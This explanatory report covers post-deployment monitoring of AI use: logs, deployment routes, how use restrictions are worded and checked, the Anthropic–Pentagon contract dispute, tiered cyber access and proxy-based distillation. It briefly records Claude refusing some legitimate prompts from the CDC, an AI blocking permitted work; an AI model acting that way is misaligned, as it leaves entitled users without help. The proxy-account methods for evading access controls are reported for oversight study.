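# Monitoring how deployed AI systems are used after release

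## What can be seen of an AI system's use, and by whom

Post-deployment monitoring means collecting and examining information about how people use an AI system after its release. The companies that run AI models do it to enforce their contracts. Governments are increasingly interested too, because many of the rules they might want to set concern what a customer does with a model, which testing before release cannot determine. Other industries have long done something similar. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, tracks the effects of medicines across the population once they are on sale. The practice is newer in AI. In *Safe beyond sale*, an essay for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Stein and Dunlop (2024) observed that most governments did not know whether their own courts or utility companies were using AI systems.

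A use restriction is a rule about end use, which is what a customer uses a system for, as distinct from who the customer is. Three such restrictions make good test cases because they fail in different ways: bans on military targeting, on help with biological weapons, and on autonomous cyber operations, in which a model attacks computer networks with little human direction. Such rules appear in acceptable use policies, the contract terms that list what customers may not do, and could also appear in export licences or treaties. Anyone checking compliance depends on records, which exist only if a machine wrote them and somebody kept them.

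### One request, from the application to the chip

Suppose an analyst types a question into an AI office assistant. Her employer bought the assistant from a software firm, which built it on another company's model.

The software firm's server handles her question first, and the firm can see more of her use than anyone else. It can log her account, the whole conversation, the files she attached and often what became of the answer, such as whether it went into an email or another program. Her employer may also hold a copy. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, offers enterprise customers a compliance log that keeps entries for 30 days. Customers that want a longer record must keep downloading it.

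The software firm then forwards the question through an API, the interface through which customers send requests to a model on somebody else's servers. The request travels under the software firm's account, so most of the information identifying the analyst is lost. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* describes a field in which an application can attach a label for its own user, such as "user_123456". The label lets the provider (the company that developed the model or runs it for customers) tell that forty requests came from one person, but the provider would have to ask the software firm for her name. If the firm buys access through a reseller, the provider's record may show only the reseller's account.

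Many requests next go to a cloud company instead of the model's developer. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells access to other companies' models through its Bedrock service, says it copies each developer's software into accounts that AWS staff operate. It says the developers cannot enter those accounts, so they see neither the logs nor the customers' prompts. Microsoft likewise withholds prompts and outputs from the developers of what it calls Azure Direct Models, which include OpenAI's. But according to an answer on a Microsoft question-and-answer page, a weaker source than formal documentation, Anthropic runs its Claude models on Microsoft's Foundry platform using infrastructure Anthropic manages. Anthropic processes the prompts, while Microsoft handles identity and billing. When a customer buys a model through Microsoft, which company has the text therefore depends on the model.

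A provider's own servers can hold a fairly full record of use. OpenAI's API documentation, as it stood online in early November 2026, describes abuse monitoring logs that may contain prompts, responses and the outputs of misuse classifiers, which are models that score requests or answers for signs of prohibited use. By default OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days. It separately holds what it calls system data, such as account details, usage statistics and billing information, which contains no customer text. Approved customers can obtain zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not store their prompts and outputs after answering but still keeps the system data. Even then, OpenAI retains images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and on written notice it can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer's use of a model to investigate severe risks.

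The last place to look is the chip, where inference (running the trained model to produce an answer) takes place. Hardly anything readable stays there. OpenAI's machines may store encrypted intermediate values beside the chip for up to 24 hours, to save work when a later request repeats the same opening text, but this cache was not designed for review. Hardware measurements are a poor substitute for readable records. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, notes that even with substantial data on hardware use, it is very hard to classify what kind of work the chips are doing, even when no one is trying to hide it. Satellite images show the rough scale of a data centre but not the computations inside.

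A usage log can hold two kinds of information. Content is the text, images or files that went in and came out. Metadata is the account, the time, the volume and the model. Metadata can show that a defence contractor's account sent two million requests in one night, but not why. Classifier outputs fall between the two, because a machine derives them from content but they can be kept after the content is deleted or shared without it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a product built on this separation, Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems examine content that stays under the customer's control and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. The customer gets the full alert and may choose to share more. An outside examiner who received only the category and severity would have to rely on the classifier's judgement and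 could not check it against the content.

### Four deployment routes

The analyst's question could have reached a model by four routes. The first two are the provider's own API and a third-party cloud such as Bedrock. The third is a customer-controlled deployment, in which the model runs on machines that the customer operates, including those on classified networks and networks with no outside connection. The fourth is a model with open weights, meaning that the developer has published its numerical parameters and anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it. The route determines what the provider, the cloud company and a government can each see by default.

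| Route | Provider | Cloud company | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own API | Account, time, volume and model; content for a limited period, unless the customer has zero data retention | Machine load and billing, if the provider rents its servers | No routine view of content; what the provider reports or the law compels it to hand over |
| Third-party cloud | No prompts or outputs on Bedrock or for Azure Direct Models; prompts and outputs for Claude in Foundry | Account and billing; content too, where it runs the model and the model's terms require retention | As above, but the cloud company may be the one holding the record |
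| Customer-controlled deployment | Only what the contract obliges the customer to share | Nothing on the customer's own machines; load and billing on rented ones | Whatever the customer logged, if the customer is one of its own agencies; otherwise what inspection or legal process yields |
| Open weights | Nothing once someone runs a downloaded copy independently | Load and billing on rented machines | What it can learn about any private computer through legal process or intelligence work |

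Contracts can change these defaults. When Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it required access to customers' content even where they used the model through Bedrock. In InfoQ's (2026) report, Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, complained that Bedrock's whole value had been as a neutral party between customers and model developers. By September, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Anthropic had changed course after objections from regulated industries. That headline is broader than AWS's documentation supports. According to the early November version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS still keeps all Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days, with a temporary exemption for eligible enterprise customers until the end of 2026. AWS now stores the text itself, its own staff may review what a classifier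 flags, and Anthropic no longer receives the text.

The same cloud service treats other models differently. For OpenAI's closed models, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier flags, and it exempts OpenAI's open-weight models from that rule. For Claude Opus 4.8, it retains nothing, regardless of the customer's settings, according to AWS's *Data retention*. The settings also apply separately in each region. Someone checking a claim about use on Bedrock therefore needs to know the model, the region, the account's settings and the date before asking for a log.

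Governments see the least of how AI systems are used. Stein and Dunlop noted that Britain's Office for National Statistics continuously receives anonymised payment data from card companies, whereas in 2024 governments had no comparable power to obtain information on how businesses were building AI models into their products. A standing channel does exist for child sexual abuse imagery, which OpenAI is legally required to report. A government can also see more than the provider when it controls the deployment. A defence ministry that runs a model on its own network, for example, may hold the only log of its use. This suits the ministry but is of little use to the provider whose terms it accepted, or to other states.

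### What the three prohibited uses look like in a log

The content of a request is most likely to reveal its purpose when someone wants help with a biological weapon. Someone who asks a model for help turning a pathogen into a weapon has stated the end use in the prompt, and a classifier or a human reader may recognise it from that one request. A careful person can hide the purpose by splitting the work into questions that a microbiology student might ask, or by spreading them over several accounts. OpenAI gives a similar reason for examining related interactions together, which is that threats can look like routine research and some harmful intentions become clear only across several exchanges. Metadata alone would rarely help, because the volume of requests need not be unusual.

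Military targeting leaves a much less distinctive record. Choosing whom or what to strike may include translating intercepted messages, identifying vehicles in aerial photographs and merging lists of locations, and newspapers and relief agencies send models very similar material. An officer's decision to put a location on a strike list is what turns this analysis into targeting, but it usually happens in another system and doesn't appear in the model's log. The account name can therefore reveal more than the text, because the same photograph suggests a different use when it comes from an air force than when it comes from an insurer. But an air force also translates menus and maintains trucks, so the account holder's identity narrows the search without proving that the model was used for targeting.

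Logs of cyber operations may look incriminating without proving misuse. A professional tester hired by a bank to probe its network asks for the same scans and attack code as an intruder. Harack and colleagues use this example to show that identical requests and answers can be compliant in one context and misuse in another. The difference is whether the network's owner has given permission, usually in a contract with the tester. Neither the provider nor the cloud company will normally have this permission on file, but an examiner can ask for it. This makes cyber operations somewhat easier to assess than targeting, where the missing document is likely to be secret.

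### Finding a breach and showing that there was none

One authentic record can be enough to establish that a customer broke a restriction, if its meaning is clear. An examiner can establish that the customer complied only by knowing that the records are complete, meaning that they cover all use. Harack and colleagues describe this asymmetry for arms control generally, where a state can show what a declared team or facility is doing but has great difficulty showing that no undeclared one exists.

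Suppose an examiner inspects each logged request with a probability of 1 per cent and, generously, that she recognises every prohibited request she reads. If the log contains *k* prohibited requests, the chance that she catches at least one is 1 − 0.99^*k*. That is 1 per cent for a single prohibited request, about 63 per cent for 100 and over 99 per cent for 500. Reading more of the log raises these chances, but even reading all of it would not reveal a request that was never logged.

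A record of a model's use is complete only if it covers every running copy of the model. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart (2024) set two conditions for determining whether anyone is using a model to make weapons. The examiner must know of every running copy, and the intended oversight must apply to each one. A flawless log of a provider's API fails the first condition if another copy runs on a classified network. The remedy they find most promising is security strong enough to confine a model's weights to a few monitored data centres, even against insiders. They estimate that this would take one to five years to develop. If the model can run on consumer hardware, they think controlling all that hardware is likely infeasible, and no one can then count every copy once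 the weights are published.

Accounting for a data centre's computing time works less well for monitoring use than for monitoring development. Chips are finite, so an examiner who can account for nearly all of that time knows that little could have gone to anything undeclared. Scher and Thiergart apply this reasoning to large training runs, which need enormous amounts of computing. A prohibited use may need very little. Harack and colleagues warn that even a relatively small amount of use might allow someone to create a biological or cyber weapon. An unexplained 1 per cent of a large data centre's time would therefore be far too much when monitoring use, though it would be tolerable when enforcing a limit on training.

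Harack and colleagues consider agreements between states, using deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They judge that rules on data-centre computations, for both developing and deploying AI, cannot be verified today but could be within a few years, given serious effort. One scheme they outline would need purpose-built verification hardware inside the data centres, plus a separate facility that both sides have inspected and trust to run checks without exposing secrets. They see severe political obstacles to verification for AI in mobile devices, above all weapons, and rate it as very limited now and still limited after five years of work. An inspection close enough to show what a weapon's software can do would also expose military secrets unrelated to the agreement, and the owner could load different software once the inspectors had left.

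The hopeful part of that finding concerns computations on hardware that a state has declared and opened to checks, which is narrower than end use. A rule that blocks requests about biological weapons fits reasonably well, since the test can run on the text itself. A cyber rule would also need a check on the user, and Harack and colleagues suggest limiting sensitive queries to specific users, such as authorised security testers. The ban on targeting involves both parts of the finding. Image analysis in a data centre might one day be verifiable as a computation without revealing its purpose. A model that selects targets aboard a drone counts as part of a weapon, and weapons are where Harack and colleagues expect the least progress.

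## Writing a use restriction that can be checked

The wording of a restriction determines what evidence could show a breach. Checking a ban on sales to armies requires knowing who the customers are, but checking a ban on autonomous weapons requires knowing who or what decided to fire, which no customer list records. Contracts between AI companies and the US military are unusually well-documented examples, because a dispute over Anthropic's terms reached two federal courts in 2026 and OpenAI published parts of its own agreement.

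### What two military contracts prohibit

In 2025, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic agreed to build prototypes of their models for the armed forces, for uses ranging from logistics to general "warfighting", according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026), an article on the news site The Intercept.

Anthropic gave the military looser terms than its ordinary customers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without a human decision. An attack on a foreign network could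 therefore comply with the military's terms but break an ordinary customer's, so an examiner needs to know which version of the policy applied to the account at the time.

Anthropic also builds some limits into the model itself. For example, it has disabled Claude from making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, according to the federal appeals court opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026).

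On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed terms for classified networks with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The clauses OpenAI published in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) first allow the department to use the system for "all lawful purposes". Under the agreement, the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", or take over other high-stakes decisions that need a person's approval under the same rules. The contract also prohibits "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information.

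On 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon amended their agreement to ban intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from commercial sellers. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had assured it that Pentagon intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

OpenAI's stated position is stricter than the contract. One of its red lines is "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", with no exceptions. The contract's published clause applies only where some other rule requires human control. To judge a claim that OpenAI forbids this use, a reader needs to know whether the claim relies on the red line or the contract.

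| Restriction | Where a breach would show first | What an examiner would still need |
|---|---|---|
| No help with making biological weapons (built into Claude) | Text of the request | Related requests, if someone has split up the work |
| No use by the NSA without a new agreement (OpenAI) | Customer's identity | Whether another office ran the agency's work through its own account |
| No domestic surveillance of Americans (both companies, in different words) | Text, if it includes personal records | Whose records they are, where the customer got them and, under OpenAI's clause, whether anyone intended surveillance |
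| No autonomous weapons (both companies, in different words) | Facts outside the system | Who approved the strike and how the weapon received its orders |
| "All lawful purposes" only (OpenAI) | Facts outside the system | What happened in the operation and the legal authority for it |

To check compliance with Anthropic's surveillance ban, an examiner would also have to count the people affected across many requests and perhaps several accounts, because one request about one American is not mass surveillance.

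### Evidence that a model directed a weapon

Suppose a drone strikes a vehicle, and investigators suspect that OpenAI's model chose the target. To establish a breach of the autonomous-weapons clause, they would have to show that the model's output directed the weapon, that no person made the decision, and that some rule required a person to make it.

In such a case, according to the D.C. Circuit, Claude might identify an object as a military target, determine that it met the criteria for an attack, and launch the strike. A provider's log could contain the first two steps, but it would contain the launch only if Claude sent the command through a connected tool. Even then, the log might not show that an officer had approved the strike on another screen. Investigators would therefore need the weapon's control records and a record of who approved the strike and when. Without these, they could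 not tell whether a log full of target assessments reflected a breach or ordinary staff work.

They would also have to determine whether any law, regulation or policy required human control of that weapon. If none did, the model could have directed it without breaching the clause. OpenAI says its contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they exist today, so that later changes cannot loosen the restriction. But in the language it published, only the Pentagon's directive on testing autonomous systems is cited by version date (25 January 2023), while "Department policy" is undated. A drafter who wanted to keep the standard from changing would need to attach the policies or cite each one by date.

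OpenAI places more weight on where the model runs. It supplies the model only through the cloud, not on edge devices (computers aboard a vehicle or weapon), and argues that fully autonomous weapons would need the model on such devices. This condition is easier to check than the clause, because a copy aboard a weapon would be a breach however it was used. But the condition would not prevent a weapon with a working data link from taking instructions from a model in a data centre, or simpler software on board from attacking targets that the model had already chosen.

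OpenAI also says that it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, because it runs its own classifiers and involves security-cleared staff. A classifier might well detect a request to choose targets, but it could not establish whether an officer approved the resulting strike unless the Pentagon's approval system supplied that record. OpenAI's claim is therefore more plausible for detecting suspicious requests than for verifying compliance with the clause as written.

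### Evidence that a purpose was lawful

"All lawful purposes" is harder to check because the phrase doesn't name a prohibited act. An examiner has to find a law that the use broke. If an officer asks a model to rank buildings by military importance, the request may support a lawful strike or an unlawful one. Whether the strike is lawful depends on who is inside the building, what the commander knows and how much harm to civilians he expects. Military lawyers may have recorded some of this, but their records are usually classified, and they work for the organisation under examination.

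The phrase works better for biological weapons, which US law bans outright. Text that reveals an attempt to make one also reveals an unlawful purpose. Whether a cyber operation is lawful again depends on authorisation, which is unlikely to appear in the log.

Anthropic objected to the phrase for a different reason. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he is right, a use could be lawful and still be one that Anthropic wanted to prevent. An obvious example is the use of data about Americans that an agency buys from commercial sellers, which OpenAI's March addition explicitly covers. Covering purchases also makes the restriction easier to check, because an examiner can look for contracts and invoices. However, the word "intentionally" weakens the restriction, because an agency that collected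 Americans' data by accident, or claimed to have done so, might not be in breach.

### Ways to enforce a restriction

The model can refuse a request, or a separate classifier can block it, before the customer gets an answer. Neither method needs a stored log or an investigator, but both work mainly from the text, so they can also turn away legitimate users. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. According to the Northern District of California, Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggested that the agency was dissatisfied with the result. The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to the evidence that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped tasks requested by government users.

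The Pentagon asked for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". Biddle found the request in P00003, a contract document that the government released in a freedom-of-information lawsuit. P00003 expands OpenAI's 2025 prototype deal, worth up to $200 million over two years. A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003.

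Both parties deny agreeing to the refusal wording. OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans said that the released document appeared to be an earlier draft, that OpenAI had rejected the language, and that the executed contract did not include it. The Pentagon also described the document as a draft, and Pentagon official Trevor Tiedeman suggested that someone had confused it with the executed contract.

There are reasons to doubt this explanation. The Intercept had asked only for final, executed documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. The executed contract would settle the question, but it would not show what model the Pentagon received under OpenAI's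 later agreement on classified networks, because it was signed in February, three weeks before that agreement.

Suspending an account requires some grounds for suspicion and the technical ability to cut the customer off. Microsoft had both when it withdrew services from an Israeli military unit in 2025. Anthropic has neither on the Pentagon's systems, because it cannot see the prompts or shut down a deployed model there. For this reason, the federal district court for the Northern District of California called Anthropic's military usage policy "a purely contractual limit".

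OpenAI names ending the contract as its remedy if the government breaches it. The threat of termination could deter a customer that depends on the model, but it would not help the provider discover a breach. Litigation has not yet tested what would prove one. Anthropic's two lawsuits challenged the government's response to the company's terms and did not accuse the Pentagon of breaking them.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

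US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic supplied dedicated models, Claude Gov, from March 2025, and that July the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare applied throughout. The federal court for the Northern District of California noted that the Pentagon's security agency cleared Anthropic for top-secret work while the bans were in force, after 18 months of vetting.

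The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a status meant to keep compromised technology out of government systems. Or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

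Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company. The formal designations followed on 3 March. One rested on a procurement statute specific to the military. The other rested on a separate supply chain law, according to an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Talks continued, and on 4 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei, wrote to him that "we are very close here".

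Hegseth's announcement was a use restriction, and the government's lawyers soon narrowed it. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a summary on the law firm Wiley's website, they told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. A contractor with a general licence could even use it to write software for a military national security system. The original ban would have been simple to check, because any payment to Anthropic would have been a breach. Under the narrower version, an examiner has to know which project Claude was used for and whether Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on it.

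Anthropic filed suit in California and petitioned the D.C. Circuit on 9 March, because each statute has its own route to court. The California court blocked the government's measures on 26 March while the case proceeded. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. It weighed a contained financial risk to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

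The final rulings also went in opposite directions. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a hearing beforehand and exceeded its authority under the military statute. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on regulating AI.

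Differences between the statutes explain part of the conflict. The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The law in the D.C. Circuit case refers to "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority held this wording requires no finding of malice. The courts' disagreement about the government's motive is harder to attribute to the wording of the statutes.

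Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in the legal news service Law360. The court had not decided by 20 November, and the September ruling stands in the meantime. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably take the case, noting that it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

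### Whether a supplier may limit lawful operations

The Pentagon's main concern is that a commander cannot rely on a tool if its supplier may object during an operation. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. He also said that an Anthropic executive, speaking to a military software vendor, had questioned Claude's use in an operation. The D.C. Circuit concluded that this dispute had left the Pentagon uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed.

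The opacity of AI models adds to the worry. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A customer that cannot inspect how a model works has to trust the company that trained it. The Pentagon argued that it could no longer trust a supplier that opposed some of its lawful uses.

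Another argument rests on democratic authority, since voters can remove a president but not a software company's executives. The appeals court majority wrote that the President and the Secretary of War must decide how to balance the competing risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses once the armed forces depend on it. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, and filed a brief supporting the government, but his argument does not depend on any suspicion of sabotage.

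Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and that it had based its proposed limits on what it knew about how its models fail. Manufacturers of other equipment also state the conditions in which it is safe to use. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that the law did not yet account for what AI could do.

Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. He also confirmed, before the government acted, that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the disputed operation. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of altering a deployed model, and the government had backed away from its claim that the company could. On trust, she pointed out that the government had threatened to compel Anthropic's services only days before treating it as a danger, and later discussed using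 the company's newest model, Mythos, in sensitive work.

Neither side disputes that the Pentagon may buy from someone else, but they disagree about whether it may exclude a supplier from other companies' military work for insisting on conditions. Anthropic warns in its request for rehearing that US companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The Pentagon's argument is a strong reason to choose a supplier with fewer conditions, but a weaker justification for the original measures, which would have barred military contractors from using Claude even in unrelated commercial work.

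The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether, under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, a cloud company that threatened to cut off the government over unpaid bills would count as a supply chain risk. The same question could arise about a provider that threatened suspension over a suspected breach of its usage terms. This gives providers a reason to avoid restrictions they would have to enforce against a government during an operation.

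### Wording for the three test cases

A restriction is easier to check when it covers something that leaves a record. A restriction on biological weapons can apply to the assistance the AI system gives, because a reviewer can compare the request and answer with a list of prohibited help. Given the trouble at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the restriction should probably include a defined exception for public health laboratories that names the approved accounts in advance.

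A clause that only bans "military targeting" gives an examiner much less to check. A drafter could instead require a named officer to approve each location, and record the time, before it enters a strike list on the basis of a model's output. An inspector with access to the strike list could then look for missing approvals. This rule would permit some targeting, so it would not satisfy a party that wanted none. That party could deny service to the units that select targets, but those units would also lose translation and maintenance help. In either case, the drafter should avoid exceptions that the provider grants by telephone during an operation, because they would put the provider in the position the Pentagon objected to.

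For autonomous cyber operations, the clause could require the customer to hold written permission from the network's owner and produce it within a fixed number of days. A bank's security tester should be able to comply easily. A military unit attacking a foreign network will never have the owner's permission, so the clause would have to accept a government order instead. The order is likely to be secret, so the contract would need to name someone with the clearance to read it.

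## Identifying the customer and reporting to governments

A provider can exempt a public health laboratory from a restriction, or refuse a particular military unit, only if it knows who is behind each account. Ordinary sign-up reveals little about this. In 2021 the US Commerce Department asked what information cloud companies collect before they open an account. Respondents described no uniform practice, but companies normally asked for an email address and a payment method, according to *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule from the department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security.

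The account and connection details a provider holds are weak evidence of who is using a model. An email address shows only that someone controls a mailbox. A payment card shows that a bank accepted somebody as a customer, though perhaps not the person using the model. The internet address behind a request suggests a location, but users can route their connections through another country. Applicants type in their organisation's name themselves, and it goes unchecked unless the provider looks it up in a company register.

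A provider can also ask for an identity document, which ties the account to a real person when it opens, and a physical security key, which makes it harder for anyone else to sign in later. Ownership records show who controls a company. These checks don't establish how the customer uses the system, so their value depends on the restriction being enforced. OpenAI's promise that the NSA would not use its services without a new agreement depends almost entirely on who the customer is, but enforcing a ban on autonomous cyber operations also requires knowing what the customer does with the system.

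### Restricting cyber capabilities to vetted users

Under tiered access, a provider gives sensitive capabilities only to customers it has vetted. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which made its models less restrictive about security work for people who passed an automated identity check. In April it added higher tiers that gave customers access to more capabilities if they completed more verification, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Customers in the top tier received GPT-5.4-Cyber, which had fewer restrictions on sensitive security tasks. Anthropic considered its Mythos Preview model too dangerous to release widely and gave access to only about 40 organisations.

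OpenAI now calls its programme Daybreak. The company introduced two access tiers alongside a later model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reported. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, such as reviewing code and analysing malware. Daybreak Red also covers authorised offensive work, such as writing attack code to test a client's network.

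The tiers matter most for GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI says has critical cyber capability. Daybreak customers received it first, on 3 September 2026, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). By late November ordinary customers could use Astra too, but OpenAI still applied its standard safeguards to them and to Blue customers. Only Red customers could get a version that refused fewer cyber requests, and some safeguards still applied to them.

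Individuals can apply only for Blue. They need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, and OpenAI turns off password sign-in on their accounts. Red is for approved businesses, apart from a few individual exceptions. Another model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires its own approval, and API customers can use it only from approved internet addresses. For GPT-5.5, an earlier model, OpenAI waived its account-security requirement for organisations that declared their sign-in system resisted phishing, and it relied on their word for this.

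The programme also leaves useful evidence. After a customer is approved, an administrator still has to switch Daybreak on for particular employees or API projects, so an examiner can ask who had it and when. An API request can also carry a setting that names the tier. If the setting is missing, GPT-6.1 Terra and later models apply standard refusals, but requests to earlier models could default to the highest tier available to the customer. A missing setting in a log of requests to an earlier model therefore doesn't show that the standard safeguards applied.

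OpenAI permits Daybreak customers to test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. It may ask applicants about their organisation, security expertise and planned work, but its published list does not mention written permission from each network's owner. A vetted tester could therefore exceed a client's instructions and keep access, at least until someone noticed. Tiered access reduces the number of people who can misuse the capability and makes them easier to find afterwards.

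### Shell companies, shared keys and resellers

A company's name may not reveal who controls it. Anthropic's terms barred use in certain regions, including China, but companies from those regions were gaining access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic extended the ban to organisations controlled by companies from those regions, wherever they operate. The ban includes any entity more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there, according to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). The Decoder noted that the change could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, and cited a Financial Times report that a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore were being used to acquire US technology.

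An examiner needs ownership records to apply this rule, and some ownership structures are hard to classify. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60 per cent of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60 per cent of the customer. The Chinese company has majority control at each step, but its economic share of the customer is only 36 per cent. Anthropic's broader wording about control would probably cover this customer, while the 50 per cent figure might not, depending on how indirect stakes are counted. The announcement does not explain the calculation or how Anthropic checks what customers tell it. Owners can also change after an account opens.

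Even an honest customer can make it hard for a provider to tell who is sending requests. An API key is a secret string that identifies an account, and anyone who holds it can send requests in the account's name. If ten employees share a key, the provider sees them as one customer. A stranger's requests may also appear under a respectable company's name if an employee leaks the key. OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers to resell their access or pass on outsiders' requests, but it still has to detect customers who break that rule.

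Commercial resellers can hide users on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Their alleged purpose was distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers allegedly bought access through proxy services. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

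The total averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which need not look odd for a working programmer. Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts, some of which shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. It attributed them by matching internet addresses, information attached to requests and, in some cases, observations from other companies. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched details in Moonshot's traffic to the public profiles of senior staff. Afterwards it tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes the fraudsters had used most.

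Anthropic published no account records with its allegations, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. It also competes with the three companies and argues in the same post for export controls. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the allegations. According to Just Security, OpenAI similarly told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain, but the method takes no special skill, and a group seeking help with a weapon or a cyberattack could buy access from the same kind of proxy.

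### The Pentagon's access through Microsoft

A provider's restriction can also fail to apply when the customer is known but gets access through another company. In 2023, when OpenAI's policies banned military use, the Pentagon experimented with OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, according to unnamed sources in a WIRED report relayed by Gizmodo. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that the service became available to the US government in 2023 and said that Microsoft's own terms applied to it. Microsoft began selling GPT-4 to defence customers that June, according to The Intercept (2024), before OpenAI's change of position on military work became public in early 2024.

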